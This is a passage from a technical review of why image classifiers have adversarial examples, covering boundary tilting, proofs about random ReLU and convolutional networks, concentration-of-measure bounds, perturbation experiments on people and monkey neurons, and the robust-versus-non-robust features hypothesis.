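Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, which they call boundary tilting, starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of image space. The images can be pictured as dots on a sheet of paper, and the classifier's boundary as a second sheet that cuts through the first along a line. If the second sheet stands upright, a dot can reach it only by moving across the paper to the line. If the second sheet leans until it is almost flat, it still cuts the paper along the same line and sorts the dots the same way, but it now lies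 just above many of them, so a small step off the paper crosses it.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" measures the tilt of a linear classifier as the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average image. The tilt can grow a great deal without affecting accuracy if the boundary leans in a direction in which the data hardly vary. In one of the paper's examples, the spread of the data in that direction is a thousandth of the spread in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the images.

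In their experiments, overfitting caused the tilting: the model fitted accidents of its training data. They replaced 5 per cent of the black-and-white images with pure noise, so that no classifier could do better than a 2.5 per cent error rate on new images. A linear SVM with a penalty that discouraged overfitting tilted by about 3 degrees and stayed hard to fool. Without the penalty, the SVM fitted every noisy training image, tilted by 87 degrees, and could be fooled by barely visible, noise-like perturbations similar to those that fool deep networks.

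On the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from about 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at a middle setting, so the most vulnerable classifiers were not the most accurate. But the penalty worked only on raw pixels. After whitening, a preprocessing step that rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, the best SVM had a 1.5 per cent error rate and adversarial examples at a distance of around 10⁻¹⁸. Whitening had magnified small variations that numerical errors left in directions that should have had none.

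Unlike the εmn argument, boundary tilting shows that accuracy and vulnerability can be nearly independent in a linear model. For deep networks it is a hypothesis, and Tanay and Griffin admitted that they didn't know how to apply a suitable penalty there. It also has difficulty explaining why adversarial examples transfer between models, since, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, models that each overfit in their own way have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt in directions of low variance.

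### What mathematicians have proved about random networks

Another test of the linear theory is whether near-linearity follows from how networks are built. Several theorems on this question apply to networks with random weights, such as untrained networks. The network takes an input x with d values and returns one number, whose sign decides the class. The theorems are about how far x must move, in L2 distance, before the sign flips.

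In a random linear classifier, the weights w are unrelated to the image x, so the products in w·x mostly cancel and the score is typically about ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ / √d, where ‖ ‖ stands for L2 length. Moving the image along the weights changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to bring the score to zero. That step is 1.8 per cent of the image's length for CIFAR-10 and 0.26 per cent for ImageNet. Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply here, because random weights don't pick up a class signal that grows with n.

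In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Schacham extended this to ReLU networks of fixed depth, up to logarithmic factors in the distance. They proved that following the gradient finds the sign change if each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their result depends on the network, not the data, so it applies even to tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly.

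Bubeck and colleagues proved that a single gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example for two-layer networks, including ones with far more units than inputs. Such a network may be complicated over large distances, but its gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than ‖x‖. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, one step flipped all 10,000 samples once the input dimension and the width both exceeded about 50. Deeper networks behaved the same way but had to be larger. For ReLU networks, the proof also works with the same direction for every input, which may help explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on many images.

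Later work removed most of the restrictions on width. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers any fixed number of layers, as long as none is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) drops that condition. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu also point out that these theorems help explain why FGSM finds adversarial examples so easily, while purely geometric arguments can show only that such examples are everywhere.

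All these results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Image models are more often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but gave no method for finding them (*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*).

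*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent over the random weights, a single gradient step flips the sign of the network's output. If most input values aren't close to zero, the length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the input x. This distance is shorter than in earlier results, and no attack can improve on its order in general, since a random linear classifier already requires a step of that order.

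The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

1. **The output is small.** Its size is at most some constant a, because the random contributions to it mostly cancel.
2. **The gradient is large.** Its length at x is at least some constant C. Each layer preserves a fixed share of the length of a typical signal, and there is only a fixed number of layers.
3. **The gradient is stable.** It changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x.

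Suppose a and C are both 1 and the output is positive. The slope along the original gradient is then at least 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 within a distance of 2, so a step of length 2 against the gradient lowers the output by at least 4/3. Because the output started at 1 or less, it ends below zero and the class flips.

The third lemma establishes near-linearity, and it was the hard part for convolutional networks. Daniely and Mehalel had to show that no layer can stretch a perturbation by more than a constant factor. A convolutional layer is a huge matrix with few independent entries, so the standard results on random matrices don't apply directly. They split the matrix by spatial frequency into many small blocks, bounded the stretching in each, and combined the bounds. As the image grows, the possible change in the gradient shrinks towards zero.

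### From random networks to trained ones

Daniely and Mehalel's theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and limits how fast the layers may widen. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network can become almost constant if its depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, which leaves no nearby boundary to cross. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. And "of order ‖x‖/√d" omits constants that depend on the depth and the activation function, so it doesn't give a perturbation budget for a particular network.

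The assumption of random weights is a more serious limit. An untrained network can't recognise anything, so flipping the sign of its output doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training also works against the first lemma by pushing the scores of training images away from zero. The boundary stays close only if the gradient grows along with the scores. Bartlett and colleagues list whether trained networks remain nearly linear as an open question, and five years later Salvatore and colleagues still call the geometric reasons for adversarial examples "mysterious".

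Daniely and Schacham ran one small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled every image to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. That is close to the distance for random networks, but the trained networks were small, and an L2 change of a few units out of 28 can be visible in a digit image.

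## Would any classifier of images be vulnerable, including people?

Three papers from 2018 go beyond the theorems on random networks, with proofs that small perturbations can fool any classifier, however it works, if images are distributed in certain ways. If this result held for photographs, better training could never remove adversarial examples, and human vision would have them too. But real photographs fit the proofs' assumptions about how images are distributed badly.

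### Concentration of measure

All three papers rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any region that fills a reasonable share of the space is close to nearly every other point.

On a globe of radius 1, a tenth of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 above or below the equator. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, all but about three points in 100 million lie that close to the equator. A point's height is one of 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so it is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The same holds whichever point is chosen as the north pole.

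Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of this sphere wrong, and that its errors fill a cap around the north pole. Heights follow a bell curve, with 1 per cent of points more than 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap begins at a height of 2.33/√3,072, or 0.042. That is 2.4 degrees north of the equator, whereas a cap covering 1 per cent of a globe's surface begins at 78 degrees north. A typical point on the 3,072-dimensional sphere is near the equator, so it is only about 0.042 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

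A cap is the best arrangement for the defender, because errors that take any other shape of the same size are on average at least as close. In a plane, a disc has the shortest edge of any shape with the same area, so adding a thin border increases its area the least. Caps have the same property on a sphere, a result known as an isoperimetric inequality. Greater accuracy helps little, since cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.086.

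### Rare errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved this bound and tested it on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres". Each input was a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to tell which sphere the point was on.

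After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it with a version of PGD that kept every point on its own sphere, so the true class couldn't change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. An error rate of one in ten million would allow an average distance to an error of at most about 0.23, so the network was close to the limit. Networks of three different designs, trained on anything from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, also came close to it.

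The theorem doesn't show that every classifier is vulnerable, because it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier is easy to write for this task. It only has to compare a point's distance from the centre with 1.15, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, based on the distances between data points. Gilmer's team also trained a simpler network that found a perfect solution when it had unlimited data. With a million training points, the same network had an estimated error rate of one in 10²⁰ but still had adversarial examples.

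The bound also depends on the data being spread evenly in all directions, and MNIST digits are not. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region along the direction in which the digits vary most. It covered 1 per cent of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with a 0.7 per cent error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so the geometry would allow errors to be about five times farther away than they were in the trained network. Boundary tilting creates errors like those in a second hypothetical region, which lay in a direction in which digits hardly vary. That region covered only 0.01 per cent of the digits, but the average distance to it was 0.084.

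Random noise is evenly spread by construction, unlike images of digits, so *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies an isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of images. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an ImageNet photograph, and a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies. The noise has a length of about 39, but a typical noisy copy lies within 0.23 (0.1 × 2.33) of a mislabelled one. This argument works for any fixed classifier, but the distance is from a noisy copy, not from the clean photograph. People also mislabel noisy pictures, but their answers vary from one viewing to the next, so their errors needn't form a fixed region of image space.

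### Classifiers that make no errors

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. They treat an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and count any perturbation that moves an image out of its class's region. At most one label can own more than half of the cube. For any other label, the rest of the cube fills at least half the space, so by concentration nearly every point is close to it. An image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

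1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the formula in this form, which corrects a misprint in the original. U is the class's highest density relative to that of images spread evenly through the cube. For pure static, U is 1, and ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.3 per cent. A distance of 1 is small, since two CIFAR-sized images of static are about 22.6 apart.

Photographs are very different from static, and U grows very quickly as a class becomes more concentrated. If a class filled only half of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, U would be 2^3,072, a number with 925 digits. The formula would then give no guarantee for ε below about 26, which is more than the distance between two images of static.

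The theorem is also weak for the L∞ norm. Even for images of static, the formula gives a negative number at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so it provides no information. Shafahi's team argue that this weakness is a real feature of the cube, because they can construct regions that grow almost as slowly as the bound allows.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute vulnerability more to the data than to the number of dimensions. Enlarging digits by repeating each pixel makes ordinarily trained networks more fragile, but they proved that it doesn't change the best achievable robustness per pixel. They also found that CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 3,072 values per image, were far easier to fool than classifiers of digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with 3,136 values, with or without adversarial training. They suspect that varied, complicated image classes have a lower U, which would reduce the maximum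 achievable robustness. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the images, the attacker and the norm.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) found a way to handle classes that fill almost no space in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that a generator turns a list of d random numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. These hidden numbers follow a bell curve, so they are well spread out even if the images lie on a thin sheet. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the hidden numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L · t. Concentration among the hidden numbers then carries over to the images. If no class contains more than half of the images, more than 80 per cent of them can be made to change label by moving them at most 2L, whatever the classifier. When images are scaled to have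 an average length of about √d, this change is relatively small if d is large.

The same argument can explain transfer. Two accurate classifiers agree on most images, so most images have a small perturbation that changes both labels, even if the classifiers work in completely different ways.

With a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and d = 100, the bound says that at least a quarter of the images change label within 10 per cent of an image's length. The networks tested were much worse than that:

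| CIFAR-10 classifier | Change that fools a quarter of images, as a share of image length |
|---|---|
| Limit for any classifier | 10% |
| VGG, ordinary training | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.20% |

Ordinary training left the Wide ResNet 500 times more fragile than the limit requires. Ten per cent of the length of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image is about 2.8, over five times the standard L2 budget of 0.5, so the bound leaves plenty of room for more robust classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues also found that fooling the VGG network took a change about 20 times larger when the altered image had to be one that the generator could produce. They proved that this ratio can be brought down to 2 for any classifier by first replacing each input with the nearest image from the generator. That step is hard to carry out well, but the proof shows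 that geometry doesn't make the extra fragility unavoidable.

### Do real classes fill enough space?

Malekzadeh Goradel's team tested the assumption behind Shafahi's theorem on real images. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box that contained all the class's images and was aligned with the directions in which those images vary. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values per image, so a larger λ means a more concentrated class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

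Even the lower figure, λ = 0.80, makes the theorem useless for photographs of seeds. The formula guarantees nothing until the perturbation changes a typical pixel value by about half the full brightness range, whereas the successful attacks in the same study changed values by a few levels out of 255.

The estimates of λ are rough because each seed class had only 300 original photographs. The calculation needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers made 100 variants of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping and similar edits. A class with more real variety would fill a larger box. But we could use the theorem to draw conclusions about the attacks in the study only if λ were below about 0.002, several hundred times smaller than the estimate.

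Malekzadeh Goradel's team cite a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, which shows that concentration is necessary for robustness but that a guarantee also requires the classes to be far enough apart. The team consider that separation generally intractable to measure for real images. The team's result therefore removes a proof that robust classifiers are impossible, but doesn't show that such classifiers exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that the sphere theorems probably don't explain practical adversarial examples on their own.

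### The same pictures at four resolutions

The theorems don't apply to such concentrated classes, but in experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, larger images still needed smaller changes per pixel to be misclassified. The researchers shrank each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side to isolate the effect of size, which they couldn't have done by comparing MNIST with ImageNet because those collections also differ in content. They used 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 foods, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten generators.

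For each collection and size, the researchers trained four kinds of network under four regimes: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and input denoising. That made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution. The attack took small gradient steps until the label changed, and they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed for a 90 per cent success rate.

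The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size. They are root-mean-square changes, measured in brightness levels.

| Pixels per side | Seeds | Food | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.46 |

The required mean squared change fell about sixfold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for generated pictures. At 64 pixels, forcing a particular wrong label took about 3.5 to 4 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack. At 400 pixels, the ratio dropped to between 2 and 3 for seeds and food, but not for the generated pictures.

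Whether the larger images are easier to attack depends on whether we measure the change to each value or the total change. A 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, so a smaller change to each value can add up to a larger total. For these most robust networks, the total L2 length rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds, from 2.0 to 5.2 for food, and from 0.9 to 1.3 for generated pictures. These increases fall between two cases. If extra pixels made no difference to robustness, as with Shafahi's enlarged digits, the length would have grown 6.25-fold. If U stayed fixed, Shafahi's bound would be the same length at any image size. An undefended ResNet-50 on the generated pictures did worse than either case, as its total length fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

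The researchers don't choose between image geometry and network design as the cause, because the usual geometric explanation requires spread-out classes, which they didn't find, yet the trend appeared in every collection they tested. The CLIP-based classifier complicates both explanations. It resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before its network processes it, so larger pictures give the attacker more pixels to change but don't give the network more inputs. The required change per pixel still fell as the pictures grew, from a mean square of 0.0000040 to 0.0000006 for food pictures without a defence.

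### What people see in a fraction of a second

Fawzi and his co-authors pointed out that their theorem covers human vision, which is the best candidate for a robust classifier of natural images. If a smooth generator with many hidden numbers describes photographs well, some small perturbations must change what people see. If people resist all small perturbations, such a generator can't describe photographs well.

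If an adversarial example must by definition still look like its original class to people, it can never fool them. To avoid this problem, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, let people with unlimited time decide the true class and then tested people with limited time.

One experiment tested people with perturbations made against ten networks at once, each fitted with an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, which is visible on a screen but generally doesn't change what an unhurried person thinks the picture shows. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". For comparison, some pictures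 were unaltered and others had the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but destroys its match with the picture.

People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on them than on unaltered pictures, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down versions. In other trials, neither answer was right. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the target class more than half of the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

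*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with the same design and number of participants, the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one. Elsayed's attacks, by comparison, succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time on two networks that had not been used to make them. Some of the human effect may have arisen because the perturbations covered up telling details. When Veerabadran's team gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5 per cent of the adversarial pictures and 8.9 per cent of the control pictures.

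### Unhurried choices

Veerabadran's team then used weaker perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might choose the more cat-like of two omelette pictures, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. Averaged over all perturbation strengths, they chose the picture the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

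The omelette design is the most convincing of the three. People chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed, so they can't simply have been picking the sharper or the more distorted one. But the effect on people was tiny at the weakest setting, with changes of two brightness levels. They followed the perturbation on 52 per cent of trials, while a network that hadn't been used to make the pictures followed it on 85.3 per cent. If people guess whenever the perturbation has no effect on them, it determined their answer on about 4 per cent of trials. The same calculation for the network gives 71 per cent.

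This kind of biased choice is much weaker than a confident misclassification. A participant who picks the more cat-like omelette still sees an omelette, and would say so if that were an option. A network under attack gives a wrong label a high probability even though the right one is available. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when they classified single pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. Their experiments show that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but they don't show that people make the same mistakes.

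How well people agree with machines about adversarial images depends heavily on which images and answer options the experimenters choose. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine gave to a fooling image, including pictures with a small patch of altered pixels near the edge. Guessing a machine's label is a different task from being fooled by the image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined this agreement and found that it was weak and highly variable, and that it fell almost to chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

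### Perturbations from robust networks

Researchers found much larger effects when they changed the network used to design the perturbation. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

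The perturbations had an L2 length of up to 30, which is about 20 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly over an ImageNet picture. People cope easily with random changes of that length, and perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected them either. With perturbations from a network trained to resist changes of length 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Mixing in a real picture of the target animal, within the same size limit, did not have this effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

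If nine people in ten no longer see a dog, it is hard to argue that the picture still shows one, and the usual definition would no longer call it an adversarial example. The budget also allows perturbations about five times as long as the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 does. But the result shows that people's category boundaries lie closer to ordinary pictures than their resistance to noise suggests. A different copy of the robust network needed a perturbation only about half as strong as people did to be disrupted equally often. On this measure, adversarial training had closed most of the gap between networks and people. Gaziv and colleagues found the effect even when they started from unrelated pictures from the internet.

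### Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex

Behaviour shows only the final answer, so Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They built a network to predict how each site would respond, attacked that network, showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, and retrained the network on the recordings. The perturbations became steadily more effective over six days.

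One study compared neurons with the units in an artificial network by dividing each change in response by how much that neuron's or unit's response normally varied across many pictures. The sites in the monkey's brain were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. With a perturbation of length 10, a picture that normally drew little response from a site could make it fire at about 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the kind of picture it normally responded to most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like that kind.

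The measured sensitivity of the neurons is a minimum, because the researchers attacked them using an imperfect model but could attack the artificial units directly. Guo and colleagues measured the monkeys' neural responses but not their choices, so the results don't show that the perturbations would make a monkey misjudge an image. The brain combines signals from many neurons, and a perturbation designed to excite one site may leave the animal's overall judgement intact.

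### Why nobody can run a white-box attack on a person

A white-box attacker knows a network's weights and can use them to calculate its gradient exactly. Nobody has a list of the connection strengths in a human brain, or the equations to calculate a gradient from them.

An experimenter could try to estimate the gradient by changing one value of the image at a time and recording a participant's answers. At three seconds a trial, testing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image once would take over two and a half hours. Such small changes would barely affect the participant's button presses, so each trial would need many repeats, and by then the participant would know the picture well. Guo's team ran 100 attacks of 250 steps each for the artificial units in their comparison.

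Every experiment on people is therefore a transfer attack, in which researchers design a perturbation using some other system and hope it also works on people. Resistance to transferred examples would be poor evidence that a network is robust, and the same standard should apply to people. Such tests can greatly underestimate how much disruption is possible, since just using a better network to design the perturbations raised it from almost none to 90 per cent.

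Elsayed's team offered two explanations for why people who had time to look resisted their attack. The brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody knows how to find, because attacks designed on networks without feedback don't carry over to the brain. Later experiments haven't ruled out either explanation.

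## Do adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from the data, whereas boundary tilting and the theorems on random networks treat them as a flaw in the classifier. In their account, images contain faint patterns that predict the label on new images as well as on the training set. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network uses these patterns. People don't notice them, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

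Later experiments confirmed that such patterns exist and that standard attacks exploit them. The experiments also found adversarial examples unrelated to these patterns.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry the object looks, or something no person would think of. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

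E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the attacker picks, for each image, the permitted perturbation δ that makes the product as low as possible. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. The attacker can push its average below zero, so that it favours the wrong class. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget.

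Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that this definition is empty because every dataset has non-robust features under it. For example, one can add to a robust feature a term that is zero on every real image but changes sharply very close to those images. The resulting feature predicts the label as well as the original, and an attacker can reverse its prediction, even though the data contain no fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition is looser than the idea it is meant to capture, but their case depends on experimental results that such artificial features could not explain.

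### Three thousand weak clues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a problem in which the features that give high accuracy also make the classifier fragile. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is random, with variance 1 and a mean of η if the label is +1 or −η if it is −1.

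Let d be 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let η be 3/√d, or about 0.054. A single weak feature has the right sign only 52 per cent of the time. Averaging all 3,072 weak features keeps the mean at 0.054 but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√d, or about 0.018. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the strong feature.

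Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, or 0.108, against the label. This is about a tenth of each feature's ordinary random variation. The mean moves from 0.054 to −0.054, and accuracy falls to 0.13 per cent. In terms of the two formulas, with the average rescaled to variance 1:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.054 | −0.054 |
| Average of all weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |
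| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.79 |

This limit applies to every classifier. Call the classes cat and dog. A cat whose weak features the attacker has reversed looks exactly like an unaltered dog whose strong feature is wrong, so any classifier must give both the same label. Such dogs are rare, because the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered inputs correctly labels at most a fraction 19e of attacked inputs. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered inputs therefore has at most 19 per cent accuracy on attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 per cent on both.

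More training data wouldn't help, since even the most accurate possible classifier is fragile. The example also avoids Tanay and Griffin's objection that the gap between classes grows along with the attacker's power. As the number of weak features rises, their average can still separate the classes even if each feature is weaker, so the attacker needs a smaller shift.

Photographs may not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness as this invented problem does. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images from different classes in standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a case where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training still produces a fragile one because it uses every predictive feature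 available.

### Tilting without overfitting

Non-robust features can also produce the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes that follow bell curves around different averages. The most accurate classifier for these classes weights each independent direction by its difference in class averages divided by its variance.

Suppose the class averages are +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second direction 40 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7 per cent of the time, but a shift of 0.125 takes a typical member of either class to the boundary. If the classifier used only the first direction, the attacker would need a shift of 1, but accuracy would fall to 84 per cent. The most accurate boundary can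 therefore be close to the data even without overfitting. In this model, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples made against the network as it learns) has the same kind of effect as increasing the variance in the second direction, which reduces that direction's weight.

### A training set for robust features

Nobody has a list of the features in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. They built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10 as follows:

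1. Train a network adversarially, and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each training image.
2. Start from another training image, picked at random, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations.
3. Give the result the label of the image whose activations it matches.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so the only features that predict the label should be those the adversarially trained network uses. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with activations from an ordinary network. All accuracies below are on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with L2 budgets.

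| Training images and method | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Distill, 2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued from this result that no standard part of training, such as the optimiser or the network design, is enough on its own to cause adversarial examples.

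The robustness was limited, though, and the often-quoted 48 per cent holds only at half the usual L2 budget. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack. They measured 18.93 per cent at the full L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85, but only 12.37 per cent at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Training without random flips and crops cut the L2 figure to 8.24 per cent. They concluded that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust.

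*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap at 8/255, where the network trained on robustified images had 2.0 per cent robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one had 61.6 per cent. But the paper attributes the gap to the robustified images. When the same procedure was applied to the new network's own activations, the resulting pictures looked more like the control set than the robustified one, so the new network had apparently found non-robust features again. If so, the experiment never fully isolated robust features, and it can't show that they are insufficient or how robust a network would be if all the non-robust features were gone.

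### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The more surprising experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a random target class for each training image, then used 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They labelled the altered image with the target class and trained a new network on the results. To a person, the new labels are wrong except where the random target happened to match the original class. A clear picture of a cat might be labelled "deer", for example.

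In one version, each image got a random target label, and in the other, every image of a class got the label of the next class on the list. The experiments also used Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, with an L2 budget of 3. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
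|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. The result is hard to explain if perturbations are meaningless noise that happens to cause errors in one network. A new network could learn to recognise that noise, but this wouldn't help it classify ordinary photographs, which don't contain it.

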